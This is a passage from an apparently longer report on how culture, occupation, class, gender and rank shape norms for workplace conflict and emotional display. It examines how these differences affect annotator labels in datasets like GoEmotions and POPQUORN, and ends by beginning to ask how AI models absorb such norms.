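Oetzel and Ting-Toomey found less evidence that circumstances matter. Whether the other person was a close friend or a superior had very little effect on how students said they behaved. But the students chose which conflict to recall, and someone who never argues with superiors can't describe such an argument. Surveys of recalled conflicts probably miss the conflicts people avoid completely more often than any others.

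In Lun and colleagues' data, students who had been more concerned about the other person's face were more likely to say that the conflict had been resolved satisfactorily, and those more concerned about their own face were less likely to. These links were about as strong in places where people emphasised face as elsewhere, which is some evidence that face-saving isn't a purely local custom. They don't establish that protecting someone's face resolves disputes, because a satisfactory ending may also lead people to remember themselves as considerate.

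### A stolen idea

At a weekly meeting, a designer hears a colleague present her plan for a new product as his own, and their manager praises it. The table gives four possible responses. The reasons are reconstructed from the theories above, not taken from a survey.

| Response | Reason for choosing it | Closest style and cultural logic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct him at once | He should answer for what he did, and silence would look like agreement | Competing; dignity or honour |
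| Speak to him privately | It may be a misunderstanding, and he can put it right without public embarrassment | Collaborating; dignity or face |
| Go through a senior person | Someone with authority can restore the credit without an open quarrel | No clear style; face, because of its emphasis on hierarchy |
| Say nothing | The team's success matters more than the credit, and a dispute would harm the team | Avoiding or accommodating; face |

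A US-based majority would probably choose the private conversation. This is an inference from surveys of conflict styles, none of which asked about a stolen idea. The American and German students in Oetzel and Ting-Toomey's study reported collaborating slightly more than competing, and avoiding conflict much less than either. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey also cite a 1998 study by Catherine Tinsley, in which Americans were more likely than Japanese or Germans to favour reconciling both sides' interests.

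Tinsley also found that Japanese participants were more likely to favour deferring to someone of higher status, so Japanese crowdworkers might prefer to involve a senior person. German participants were more likely to favour applying regulations, so German crowdworkers might choose a response that isn't in the table, such as pointing to a company rule about crediting people's work.

Crowdworkers for Social Chemistry 101 wrote their own rules instead of choosing from a list, and could write separate rules for each person in a situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues give four example rules, including "People should not steal from others" and "It is OK to want to take revenge." For the designer's situation, a crowdworker might write "It's wrong to take credit for someone else's idea" and "It's good to stand up for yourself at work." People in most places would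 probably accept the first rule. The second favours speaking up but doesn't specify whether to do it in the meeting or afterwards, which is where the cultures differ most.

The best response also depends on facts that neither rule covers. In a 2005 revision of her theory, Ting-Toomey proposed that people become more concerned about their own face when the issue is important, when the other person is an outsider or when the two differ in status. A designer who would normally say nothing might speak up if her promotion depended on the plan. If the colleague were her manager, she might be just as angry but have more to lose by correcting him in public.

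Chinese annotators might also choose the private conversation, much as the Zhihu user advised reasoning with elders when few people are around. The majority labels would then match, even though the annotators might have different conversations in mind. One designer might tell her colleague, "You presented my plan as yours, and I'd like you to correct that with our manager." Another might compliment his presentation and suggest that they present the next stage together, leaving him to infer her complaint. If a developer asked annotators which approach a chatbot should recommend, those used to open complaints might find the indirect one evasive, while those used to protecting a colleague's face might find the direct one needlessly harsh.

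## How do norms for showing emotion differ between cultures?

Whichever response the designer chooses, she also has to decide how much of her anger to let her colleague see. Learned norms that psychologists call display rules guide this decision. They cover which emotions to show, how strongly, to whom and where. The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the idea in 1969. Matsumoto's *Culture and Emotional Expression* lists six ways of handling a feeling under these rules. In *Emotion display rules at work in the global service economy*, Grandey, Rafaeli and colleagues scored the six from least to most expressive for a survey of employed people.

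| Way of handling the feeling | Score | What the designer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise | 1 | Keep a blank face |
| Mask | 2 | Smile and congratulate him |
| Qualify | 3 | Show her anger, but with a wry smile that softens it |
| Tone down | 4 | Sound mildly annoyed when she is furious |
| Show as felt | 5 | Let him see exactly how angry she is |
| Amplify | 6 | Act angrier than she is so that he takes her seriously |

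The scores make it easy to compare countries, but a group's average may not match any member's answer. If half of a group would keep a blank face and the other half would show their anger as they felt it, the average is 3, the score for softening the anger with a smile.

### Japanese and American film viewers

The first evidence for display rules came from an experiment Ekman reported in 1972. Japanese and American students watched stressful films, first alone and then with an experimenter present, without knowing that the researchers were recording their faces. When alone, the two groups made similar expressions, and Ekman's counts of how often each emotion appeared correlated at 0.88 between them. When the experimenter was there, the Japanese students tended to smile, while the Americans mostly went on showing negative emotions. Ekman concluded that the Japanese students were following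 a rule to mask unpleasant feelings in company.

The 0.88 correlation shows that the same emotions were common in both groups. The groups could still have differed in how expressive they were, because the correlation would be just as high if one group had made every expression twice as often.

Alan Fridlund, a psychologist who regards facial expressions as signals to other people, later rejected Ekman's interpretation. He argued that the Japanese students may have smiled to be polite to the experimenter, without concealing anything. He also argued that people who are alone can still react to an imagined audience, so their faces don't show only what they feel. On either account, the two groups behaved differently in front of the experimenter. But an annotator who labels such a smile "hidden disgust" is accepting Ekman's interpretation.

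The experiment also doesn't show which fact about the experimenter mattered. Matsumoto thinks the Japanese students were responding to someone of higher status, whereas *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life* (Paoli, Giubilei and De Gregorio, 2022) describes the experimenter as a stranger. The students might have frowned freely in front of an unknown student if status was the reason, or in front of a professor they knew well if unfamiliarity was the reason.

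Some display rules seem widely shared. At the 2004 Olympics, Matsumoto and a colleague photographed judo competitors from 35 countries. Of the 42 who lost their medal match, only one smiled when it ended. At the medal ceremonies, about half an hour after the day's last match, 54 of the 56 athletes smiled as they received their medals, although the silver medallists had just lost their finals. The researchers found no cultural differences in this, but they had too few athletes from each country to compare more than three broad groups: North America and Western Europe, East Asia, and everywhere else.

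### Surveys of display rules

Few researchers have filmed people from several cultures in more than one situation, so most evidence on display rules comes from questionnaires. *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2008) surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. People in individualist countries favoured showing more emotion overall. Canada was near the top, at about 0.5 on the survey's expressivity score, and Hong Kong was at the bottom, at about 0.4. In every country, people favoured showing more emotion to their in-group, such as family and close friends, than to less familiar people.

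Grandey and colleagues report that people in more collectivist countries were less accepting of anger towards close friends, but collectivism made no difference to how people viewed anger towards acquaintances. This fits the usual explanation that collectivist cultures restrain emotion to protect harmony within the group. A rule of thumb such as "It's rude to show anger" leaves out who the anger is aimed at.

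The theory is hard to apply to the workplace because researchers disagree about whether colleagues belong to the in-group or the out-group. *Emotion displays in media* (Vander Wege, Sánchez González et al., 2014) gives colleagues as an example of the out-group, while Grandey et al. treat them as the in-group. The theory predicts a large difference between collectivist and individualist countries in how people view anger at a coworker if colleagues are in the in-group, but little difference if they are in the out-group.

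A 2009 survey by Safdar and colleagues of 835 Japanese, Canadian and American students found that the Japanese students were less accepting of showing anger, contempt and disgust than both North American groups, and less accepting of showing happiness and surprise than the Canadians. Paoli and colleagues note that the three groups did not differ on sadness or fear. Pools of Japanese and American annotators might therefore disagree about whether shouting at a colleague is appropriate, but agree about looking sad at work.

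Questionnaires can also exaggerate differences. *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* (Dzokoto, Osei-Tutu and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which Americans endorsed showing emotion more than Japanese participants did, partly because Americans were more likely to see themselves in an unrealistically positive light.

In 2007, van Hemert and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 190 studies from 29 countries. According to Vander Wege and colleagues, it confirmed the link between individualism and expressiveness, and found that stable, democratic countries with better human rights records also allowed more expression. But individualism and these other traits tend to occur together, so the result can't show that individualism is the cause. The differences between countries also became considerably smaller once van Hemert and colleagues corrected for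 statistical artefacts and differences in method.

### Expressive West, restrained East?

Matsumoto's chart doesn't fit well with the contrast between an expressive West and a restrained East to which many accounts reduce these findings. Zimbabwe is near the top with Canada. Mexico, Brazil and India appear to be above Germany, Italy and Switzerland. Within Western Europe, Denmark and Belgium are near the United States, while Switzerland is close to Indonesia. Countries next to each other on the chart differ only slightly, and with an average of about 160 respondents per country, some of the order is probably due to chance.

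Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia are counterexamples to the theory that collectivist societies restrain emotion to keep the peace. In *Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America* (2024), Salvador and colleagues found that Latin Americans openly expressed positive emotions that bring people together, such as feeling close to someone, while European Americans favoured positive emotions that set a person apart, such as pride. Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less than either group. A society can therefore value harmony and expect people to maintain it by showing warmth. An annotator from such a society might consider a blank face in a meeting unfriendly, where a Japanese annotator would consider it polite.

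Evidence from Africa is thin. Dzokoto and colleagues searched a collection of proverbs for rules about emotion. The proverbs come from the Akan, a people of Ghana and neighbouring countries. Some discourage displays of pride, and in general the collection makes individuals responsible for managing their feelings around others. Proverbs record traditional ideals and don't show how many Ghanaians share those ideals, but Akan speakers still use proverbs on the radio and in pop songs. These proverbs and Zimbabwe's position on the chart suggest that "African" is no more useful a category than "Western".

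Romania and Turkey also do not fit the simple contrast. In the display-rule surveys, Turkish students favoured less expression than Americans but more than students in Hong Kong. In interviews about raising preschoolers, Japanese parents stressed restraint, but Romanian and American parents did not. However, the Romanian parents were keener than the American mothers to shield their children from negative emotions, including their own anger.

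Vander Wege and colleagues distinguish "powerful" negative emotions, such as anger and contempt, from "powerless" ones, such as sadness and fear. They argue that individualist cultures tolerate anger because it asserts the self, and discourage sadness because it can threaten self-esteem. In their account, collectivist cultures do the reverse because anger threatens the group and sadness doesn't. They predicted that American storybooks for preschoolers would show anger more often and sadness less often than Romanian and Turkish ones, and their results mostly supported their hypotheses. However, the study used only ten books from each country, and storybooks are indirect evidence about norms in offices. If the distinction carries over, American annotators would be relatively lenient about a raised voice and strict about tears.

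The most direct challenge to the idea of an expressive West is research on the gap between what people feel and what they show. In *Is societal progress muting the expressivity of negative emotions*, Yeung, Albert and colleagues (2026) analysed reports from 12,549 people in 48 nations. Summarising this research, Yeung (2025) writes that people express anger and sadness less often than they feel them, and that the gap is especially large in highly developed societies, which include most of the West.

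This seems to contradict van Hemert's meta-analysis. It also seems to contradict a 37-country study, cited by Paoli and colleagues, in which people in wealthier, more democratic and more individualist countries cried more often. But these studies measure different things. If people in one country feel angry ten times a month and show it five times, while people in another feel angry four times and show it every time, the first group shows anger more often but also hides it more often. How often people show or hide anger doesn't establish whether they approve of showing it, which a dataset of injunctive norms would need to record.

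### Anger, happiness and tears at work

*Understanding Emotional Display Rules at Work and Outside of Work* (Moran, Diefendorff and Greguras, 2013) compared norms for showing emotion in the United States and Singapore. The norms allowed less expression of all six emotions studied at work than outside it. Singaporean norms allowed less expression of anger, sadness and fear than American norms did, but the two countries did not differ overall on happiness, contempt or disgust. The difference for sadness also depended on the respondent's gender and on whether the setting was work. A developer therefore couldn't turn American norms about sadness into Singaporean ones by making every rule slightly stricter.

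Grandey and colleagues asked 411 students in four countries, all with recent paid work, what they should do when they felt angry or happy with a particular customer, supervisor or coworker. Asking what they should do measures injunctive norms. The table gives the average answers on the six-point scale from the start of this section, where 2 means masking the emotion and 5 means showing it as felt.

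| Emotion and who sees it | France | Israel | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, customer | 2.52 | 2.27 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Anger, supervisor | 2.88 | 3.32 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Anger, coworker | 4.11 | 4.24 | 3.27 | 3.86 |
| Happiness, customer | 4.11 | 4.48 | 4.46 | 5.09 |
| Happiness, supervisor | 4.23 | 4.62 | 4.41 | 5.06 |
| Happiness, coworker | 4.83 | 4.89 | 4.93 | 5.05 |

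How acceptable people find anger depends more on who receives it than on the respondent's country. On average, respondents rated anger 1.7 points more acceptable with coworkers than with customers, while the largest gap between two countries in any row of the table is 0.98 points. Diefendorff and Greguras likewise found in *Contextualizing Emotional Display Rules* that people controlled their emotions most with customers and least with coworkers. After Grandey and colleagues accounted for age, gender and work experience, country explained 9% of the variation in answers about anger at coworkers, 3% for supervisors and 4% for customers.

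The Americans' answers about showing emotion to customers were closer to the Singaporeans' than to the French participants'. The Americans and Singaporeans answered almost identically about anger, while the French were 0.44 standard deviations more accepting of it than the Americans. On showing happiness, the Americans were 0.47 standard deviations above the Singaporeans and 0.75 above the French. Grandey and colleagues open with an exchange from an earlier study, in which a customer remarks that all the cashiers in America smile and the cashier replies, "So go to America. What do you want from me?" They suggest that American companies have spread the rule of "service with a smile" around the world, with some resistance.

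Some of these gaps are large enough to change a majority label. Suppose crowdworkers were asked whether it is acceptable to let a coworker see your anger, and the three most expressive answers counted as "yes". If individual answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 44% of the Singaporeans and 74% of the Israelis would say yes. A majority of five Singaporeans would choose "acceptable" about 39% of the time, compared with 89% for five Israelis. If the question were about anger at a customer, most people in all four countries would say no, and the labels would nearly always match.

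The study is a limited guide to workplaces. The respondents were students in their early to mid-twenties, mostly with experience in service jobs, and each country's sample had 79 to 149 people. Singapore was the only collectivist country, so anything distinctive about Singapore could be mistaken for an effect of collectivism. The article's text also reports that Singaporeans were significantly less accepting of anger at supervisors than Americans were, but the averages differ by only 0.06 points and the article's table lists no such difference.

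*The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace* (Cheshin, 2020) reviews research on what happens when people break display rules at work by showing an emotion that others consider inappropriate. The review draws on a model of anger with two thresholds. Below the first, people keep their anger to themselves, so nobody learns about the problem that caused it. Above the second, others consider the display improper and turn against the person who made it. Anger between the two thresholds can get the problem fixed. Supervisors have more room between the thresholds than their subordinates do, so the same outburst may be acceptable from a manager and improper from an assistant. People who followed a label that read only "showing anger at work is inappropriate" would stay below the first threshold and leave the problem unsolved.

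Cheshin argues that groups with more power usually decide what counts as appropriate, and that business norms reflect traditionally masculine expectations. The review also notes that Western workplaces generally expect people to control even positive emotions, which is another exception to the pattern of Western expressiveness.

Norms about expressing anger can change how people respond to it in a negotiation. Adam, Shirako and Maddux (2010) found that European American participants made larger concessions to an opponent who expressed anger than to one who did not, while Asian and Asian American participants made smaller ones. In a further study, the researchers told some participants that expressing anger was appropriate in the negotiation and others that it was inappropriate. Asian and Asian American participants who were told it was appropriate conceded about as much as European Americans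 typically did, and European Americans who were told it was inappropriate conceded as little as Asian and Asian American participants typically did.

The researchers changed only the stated norm, so the experiment is better evidence than a survey that beliefs about appropriateness cause the difference. It also suggests that these beliefs can be easy to change, at least during an experiment. A chatbot's advice to "show some frustration so they know you're serious" would help in some negotiations and hurt in others.

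Research on crying at work is scarcer. Cheshin cites a study in which people ridiculed medical students who cried and considered them unprofessional, and another in which leaders who showed sadness in a crisis received better ratings than those who showed anger. Kamiloğlu, Manokara and colleagues (2024), in *When to Laugh, When to Cry*, asked 1,120 people in the United States, Türkiye, China and the Netherlands how appropriate their community would find ten sounds, including crying, laughing, growling and moaning. In an earlier study, Americans had rated crying among the more acceptable sounds and had allowed more freedom in private and among close friends or family. The four-country study found largely the same, with some variation between cultures. However, an office falls somewhere between a private and a public setting, and colleagues are often neither close friends nor strangers, so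 the study is less informative about crying in front of a manager than about crying at home or on a bus. The twenty-year rise in the acceptability of crying has a similar limitation, because it is an average over many settings.

### Naming an emotion and judging its display

Culture can affect both how annotators name the emotion in a face or a piece of text and whether they think the person should have shown it. Suppose an employee writes to a colleague, "This is the third time I've asked for these figures." Two annotators could both see annoyance but disagree about whether the message is acceptable. They could also agree that people shouldn't show annoyance to colleagues but disagree about whether this message shows any.

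People from different cultures agree fairly well when they name emotions in faces. Matsumoto describes a study in which 548 people chose an emotion for each of a set of photographs of the Olympic judo competitors. The researchers already had an expected answer for each photograph, based on which facial muscles had moved. For 110 expressions from the end of matches, the most common answer matched the expected one 84 times among US-born Americans, 91 times among Japanese participants and 80 times among the British. Japanese display rules did not seem to make the Japanese participants any worse at recognising other people's emotions from their faces. But the participants chose from a short list of emotions, which makes agreement easier than if they had used their own words.

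The agreement is weaker for how strong an emotion is. *Emotion perception across cultures* (Engelmann and Pogosyan, 2013) describes an experiment in which American and Japanese viewers rated how strongly a face displayed an emotion and how strongly the person felt it. The Americans gave higher ratings for the display, and the Japanese for the feeling. In a follow-up with faint expressions, the Japanese viewers thought the person felt more than the face showed, while the Americans saw no such difference. One possible explanation is that people who are used to others toning down their emotions have learned to correct for it. If the same habit applies to text, a Japanese annotator might read "I was a little surprised by your decision" as a serious complaint, and an American might read it as mild surprise.

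People also recognise emotions somewhat better in members of their own culture, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' psychology textbook *Emotions and Culture*. Dzokoto and colleagues cite a study in which people in Quebec treated tightened muscles around the eyes as a sign that a smile was genuine, while people in Gabon did not. The two groups could therefore label the same photographs differently for "joy" even if they agreed about when people should smile.

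*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a widely used dataset for naming emotions in text, shows that a dataset's annotators and text can come from different places. It contains about 58,000 English comments from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately American. The 82 annotators were all native English speakers in India. They marked which of 27 emotions the writer was expressing, or chose "neutral". Three people labelled each comment, with two more added if the first three chose no emotion in common.

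At least two annotators agreed on an emotion for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Demszky and colleagues trained their models only on labels that at least two annotators had chosen, which amounts to a majority vote when a comment has three annotators.

Demszky and colleagues noted the annotators' location and cited research showing that English speakers in India and the United States judge emotion along largely the same dimensions. But that research used recordings of speech. A listener can hear anger in a voice without understanding the slang, while a reader of a Reddit comment has to rely on the words alone.

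In *30% of Google's Emotions Dataset is Mislabeled* (2022), Surge AI rechecked 1,000 of the dataset's comments and judged 308 of the labels to be wrong. Its examples include an expletive-filled cheer labelled as anger and a sarcastic remark about cold fast food labelled as love. Surge AI blamed the annotators' unfamiliarity with American idiom and the lack of context shown with the comments. It sells labelling services, so it had a commercial reason to find fault, and it did not test how American annotators would have done under the same conditions. The missing context probably caused some of the errors and would have misled annotators anywhere.

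These errors concern what the writer felt. The annotators did not have to judge whether the writer should have shown it, so the dataset is poor evidence about Indian display rules. A company could still use the dataset to build a tool that warns employees when their messages sound angry. The tool would detect anger as a group of Indian annotators recognised it in mostly American writing, and apply the company's rule that anger doesn't belong in messages at work. If it flagged an enthusiastic message, it would be misidentifying the emotion, but better emotion labels wouldn't stop it from flagging a justified complaint, because that would result from the company's display rule.

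Newer datasets match the annotators to the text more closely. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 languages, many of them from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America, and fluent speakers labelled the text in each one. *EthioEmo* (Belay and colleagues, 2025) does the same for four languages spoken in Ethiopia: Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. *BRIGHTER* also treats Brazilian and Mozambican Portuguese separately, which avoids assuming that people who share a language read emotion in the same way. Annotators in both projects named emotions but were not asked whether expressing them was appropriate, so the labels don't show whether a Brazilian and a Mozambican would approve of the same angry message.

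## Do norms about conflict and emotion differ by occupation and class?

Annotators who share a text's language and country may still know nothing about the workplace it describes. A crowdworker asked whether a nurse should have snapped at a surgeon may never have worked on a hospital ward. Freelance labellers who work alone at home have no manager to contradict and no colleagues to overhear a quarrel, yet they may be judging conduct in an office or on a building site. Even in a nationally representative pool, most annotators would be outsiders to any given occupation, because few people work in any one of them.

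Many annotators have had other jobs, however. McCormick-Huhn and Shields (2021) asked participants in *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger* about their work experience. In the three experiments with adults of all ages, 83% to 87% had worked in an office, compared with 23% in the experiment with students. So online participants may be reasonable judges of office manners. They probably know much less about hospital wards and building sites, where fewer people have worked.

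### Emotional labour

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labour in 1983 for "the management of feelings to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display". She used it for public roles such as paid work, and called the same effort in private life emotion work (Liu, 2023, *Are you really smiling?*). She also distinguished surface acting from deep acting. A waiter who hides his irritation behind a smile is surface acting, because he changes only what others see. If he calms himself by considering that the customer may have had a bad day, he is deep acting.

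The emotions workers are expected to show depend on the job. Restaurants want waiters to seem warm, while a judge who beamed at one side's lawyer would look biased. A police officer taking a statement is supposed to stay neutral, and a debt collector may need to sound stern. A rule of thumb such as "It's good to be friendly at work" suits the waiter much better than the debt collector. According to Liu's review of earlier research, intense expressions are more appropriate when people are resolving a high-stakes conflict than in ordinary service, and restraint is more appropriate in formal settings than in informal ones.

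Most research on emotional labour concerns service jobs, so the display rules of courts and collection agencies are less well documented. Even in service work, employees do not always follow the official rules. For *Emotional Labor* (2019), Yang, Chen and Zhao asked 110 Chinese employees, including bank tellers and drivers, how they treated customers when they were busy or in a dispute. Controlling one's emotions was the most common theme, with 271 statements such as "The customer is always right". But another 129 statements described expressing negative emotions, including "I get into fights with customers". Most annotators have been customers far more often than tellers, so they may judge such a lapse as a customer would.

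### Class and speaking up

Social class may affect whether people think it is good to put their own wishes first. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, argue that middle-class Americans learn to see good actions as those that express their preferences and influence their surroundings, while working-class Americans learn to adjust to other people and show respect for authority.

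In their first experiment, an experimenter offered each of 89 White adults a pen as a thank-you gift and mentioned that there were others in a drawer. About 75% of the working-class participants took the offered pen, compared with 52% of the middle-class participants, defined as those with a four-year degree. With a sample this small, the data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from about 3 to 42 points.

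People who had more say over how they did their jobs were more likely to ask to see the other pens. Differences in control at work seemed to explain part of the class gap, although that result fell short of statistical significance. If the result is right, people's jobs can influence how they behave outside work.

The other two studies were about attitudes. In one, 787 White undergraduates wrote down words they associated with "choice". Negative words made up 19% of the working-class students' answers and 14% of the middle-class students' answers, though both groups wrote far more positive words than negative ones. In the last study, 65 White women watched a woman either choose a shirt or accept one from the experimenter. Working-class observers liked the shirt better when she had accepted it. This study is the closest of the three to annotation because participants reacted to another person's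 behaviour, but they rated the shirt and not the behaviour.

None of these experiments measured whether people speak up. Taking a pen that someone offers you is a much smaller concession than staying silent when your manager is wrong. The theory doesn't clearly predict silence either, since Stephens and Townsend (2013) write that working-class life produces people who are responsive to others but also "tough, strong, and resilient". Someone raised this way might defer to a manager but answer an equal bluntly.

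The relationship between class and expressing anger seems to differ by country. *Culture, inequality, and health* describes a comparison of American and Japanese adults by Park and colleagues, in which Americans of lower social standing expressed more anger than those of higher standing, apparently because they were more frustrated. In Japan, people of higher standing expressed more. A developer therefore couldn't use the same adjustment in both countries to correct for the class makeup of a crowdworker pool.

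Neither class dominated Social Chemistry 101's pool of crowdworkers. But a single crowdworker wrote each rule, so that person's background could determine whether a rule about disagreeing with a boss favoured candour or deference.

### Who loses status for showing anger?

People may also judge the same behaviour differently depending on who does it. In *Can an angry woman get ahead?*, Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008) ran three studies in which participants judged men and women who expressed emotions in a professional setting. Both male and female participants thought that angry men deserved more status than sad men, but that angry women deserved less than angry men. Women lost status by expressing anger whether they were described as a trainee or a chief executive.

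Later results conflict. For *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race* (2020), Marshburn, Cochran and colleagues showed 630 Californian students a profile of a job applicant who had become either angry or sad when a coworker challenged them. The researchers also varied the applicant's gender and race. The table shows the angry applicants' average status minus the sad applicants', calculated from the study's group averages. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75.

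| Applicant's race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Black | −0.21 | +0.17 |
| Asian | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| Latino | −0.36 | +0.01 |

Averaged over all four races, anger lowered women's status by 0.35 and men's by 0.09. Marshburn and colleagues conclude that anger lowers women's status whatever their race. Among White applicants, however, men lost almost as much status as women. Each average comes from only 31 to 44 students, so differences between races could easily be due to chance.

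McCormick-Huhn and Shields expected to confirm the 2008 result but found the opposite. Their 1,095 participants read illustrated stories about an employee who gets angry over being reassigned, and rated angry Black and White women more favourably than angry White men. The data were collected in early 2018, when the #MeToo movement was drawing attention to the mistreatment of women at work. The researchers suspected this had made people more sympathetic, and the ratings did depend on how much participants followed such news and whether they believed workplaces disadvantage women. If that explanation is right, a label about women's anger could go out of date within a few years.

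The largest of these studies of gender found that expressing anger usually lowered the status of both men and women. Porat and Paluck (2024), in *Anger at work*, ran four experiments with 3,852 Americans, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In one scenario, a worker opens a laptop in a meeting where the rules forbid it, and a colleague called John or Amanda objects. Participants thought the colleague deserved less status after an angry objection (5.58 on an 11-point scale) than after a sad one (6.37). A second experiment added a version in which the colleague objects without emotion. Anger lowered the colleague's status compared with that version, but sadness did not.

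Women paid no extra penalty in any of the four experiments. In the last one, angry men received the lowest ratings of all.

The reason for the anger also mattered. In the third experiment, participants gave angry and sad job applicants similar status when the applicant described losing a client because of a colleague's personal errand. When the cause was traffic instead, the penalty for anger returned. The designer whose colleague stole her idea might therefore not be penalized for anger that would count against her if she were complaining about a laptop. Intensity also matters. *When does anger boost status?* (Gaertig, Barasch and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies with 4,027 participants, in which people considered extremely angry individuals less competent and less warm than mildly or moderately angry ones.

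Porat and Paluck recruited through MTurk and Prolific, another website that pays people to take part in studies. Their results are therefore good evidence of what American crowdworkers would say about anger in an office, but weaker evidence of what happens in offices, because participants were reading about strangers.

Research on race has produced a similar reversal. In 2012, Livingston and colleagues reported that Black women leaders, unlike White women, did not lose status for behaving dominantly towards an employee. *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,996 adults and found that Black women, White women and men all lost status. FORRT's *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?*, a replication database entry, lists an earlier attempt that also failed to reproduce the 2012 result. Dominance and anger are different, but research on both now suggests that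 the penalty applies widely, and there is less support for special rules by gender or race.

The evidence for a difference by rank is older and more consistent. Porat and Paluck cite research in which people judged anger to be more appropriate when it came from high-status people. They also cite Sloan's 2004 analysis of 320 incidents of anger at work. High-status workers reported feeling angry less often than low-status workers, but were three times more likely to report showing it.

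Annotators who read "An employee shouted at a colleague" are left to imagine the employee's rank, gender and race. Suppose 60% of annotators would accept the outburst from a manager and 30% would accept it from an assistant. If 70% picture a manager and the rest picture an assistant, 51% will call the outburst acceptable (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3). If only 60% picture a manager, 48% will. The majority label changes even though nobody's standards have changed. Either label is also wrong for one of the two employees, because most annotators would accept the outburst from a manager but not from an assistant.

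Researchers could avoid this by specifying who the employee is and showing different versions to different annotators, as the experiments on anger did, because annotators who saw both versions might give matching answers to appear fair. If the labels then differed by the employee's gender or race, the developer would have to decide whether a chatbot should warn users about the double standard, challenge it or repeat it.

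### POPQUORN's workplace emails

The most relevant dataset for class differences in annotation is POPQUORN, which Pei and Jurgens (2023) present in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. It contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people recruited through Prolific to match the US population on sex, age and race, but not on education, class or occupation.

One of its four tasks was to rate the politeness of workplace email. The 3,718 messages included 1,372 sent by senior managers at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The other 2,346 were versions that participants had rewritten to sound more polite in a work setting. A group of 506 people gave 25,042 ratings from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite), imagining that each email they rated came from a colleague. The table shows some differences between groups after Pei and Jurgens accounted for the other characteristics and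 for differences between emails.

| Annotators | Compared with | Difference in politeness rating |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | High school | −0.145 |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.135 |
| Women | Men | −0.042 |
| Black | Asian | +0.192 |
| White | Asian | +0.060 |
| Aged 50 to 54 | Aged 18 to 25 | +0.305 |

People with degrees found the same emails slightly less polite than people without degrees did. Pei and Jurgens suggest that this reflects the higher social status of people with degrees, but they did not measure status separately from education. The gap is small compared with the effect of rewriting an email, which raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.6.

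A gap of 0.145 points would change few majority labels. If individual ratings of an email on the borderline between polite and impolite had a standard deviation of one point, about 53% of high-school graduates and 47% of college graduates might call it polite. With seven annotators, roughly the average per email in POPQUORN, the chance of the majority label being "polite" would be 56% if all seven were high-school graduates and 44% if all were college graduates. Education would make almost no difference for an email well away from the borderline.

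The gap is also less certain than it appears. Each person rated about 50 emails, but the analysis seems to treat those ratings as if they came from different people, so one unusually strict graduate counts as about 50 people. Politeness also differs from acceptability. A graduate might consider "Send me the figures by noon" impolite but acceptable from a busy colleague.

According to Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, POPQUORN also records annotators' occupations, but Pei and Jurgens report no results by occupation. Other researchers could use the data for a first look at whether occupation matters. They would have to group jobs broadly, because dividing 506 people among 20 occupations would leave only about 25 in each.

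### How to test the effect of occupation

Few studies have directly tested whether occupation changes social-judgment labels. Schäfer and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Frenda and colleagues that examined how perceptions of irony vary with employment status and other traits. But employment status doesn't distinguish a nurse from a bricklayer, and spotting irony is different from judging conduct.

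A convincing study would recruit nurses, construction workers, office staff, debt collectors and full-time crowdworkers from one country. All of them would judge the same incidents, such as an assistant correcting a manager in front of others, set in each of these workplaces. The researchers would vary the rank and gender of the person in the incident, and ask participants separately how common the behaviour is and whether they approve of it. Where possible, they would also need people with and without degrees in each occupation, to separate the effect of a job from the effect of class.

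The main result would be how often the crowdworkers' majority label differed from the label given by people who do the job, because two groups can be equally strict on average and still hold opposite views of particular behaviours.

If 55% of one occupation and 45% of another approved of a behaviour, the study would need about 390 people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing five occupations would require about 1,950 people, not many more than POPQUORN had. Paying each person for half an hour at POPQUORN's rate of $12 an hour would cost about $11,700 before platform fees, although nurses and construction workers might be harder to recruit at that rate.

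Such a survey couldn't show whether nurses learn their norms on the ward or people with those norms choose nursing. Researchers could investigate that by following trainees through their first years at work. A developer choosing annotators would only need to know whether the labels differ.

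## Do AI models carry the norms of their annotators?

If nurses and crowdworkers label the same incident differently, the difference affects a chatbot's users only if the model learns it in training. Models sometimes clearly do learn the norms in their training data. When Forbes and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the rules in Social Chemistry 101, the model wrote more rules like them. But commercial chatbots learn from many datasets, so it is harder to tell where their norms come from.

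A model can also "carry" a norm in several senses. It might accurately predict what Americans think of crying at work, assume American standards when a user names no country, or recommend American manners to everyone. A model that predicts American opinion very well could still give advice that few Americans would give.

### Three routes into a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model learns from what the writers of that text say about subjects such as tears, quarrels and managers. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as mostly English and mostly written by Western web users. Annotators' norms can also enter at this stage, because Social Chemistry 101 is public and the collection may include a copy.

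The developer then adjusts the model using ratings of its replies. These ratings reflect the raters' norms, and often those of the company that selected and instructed the raters.

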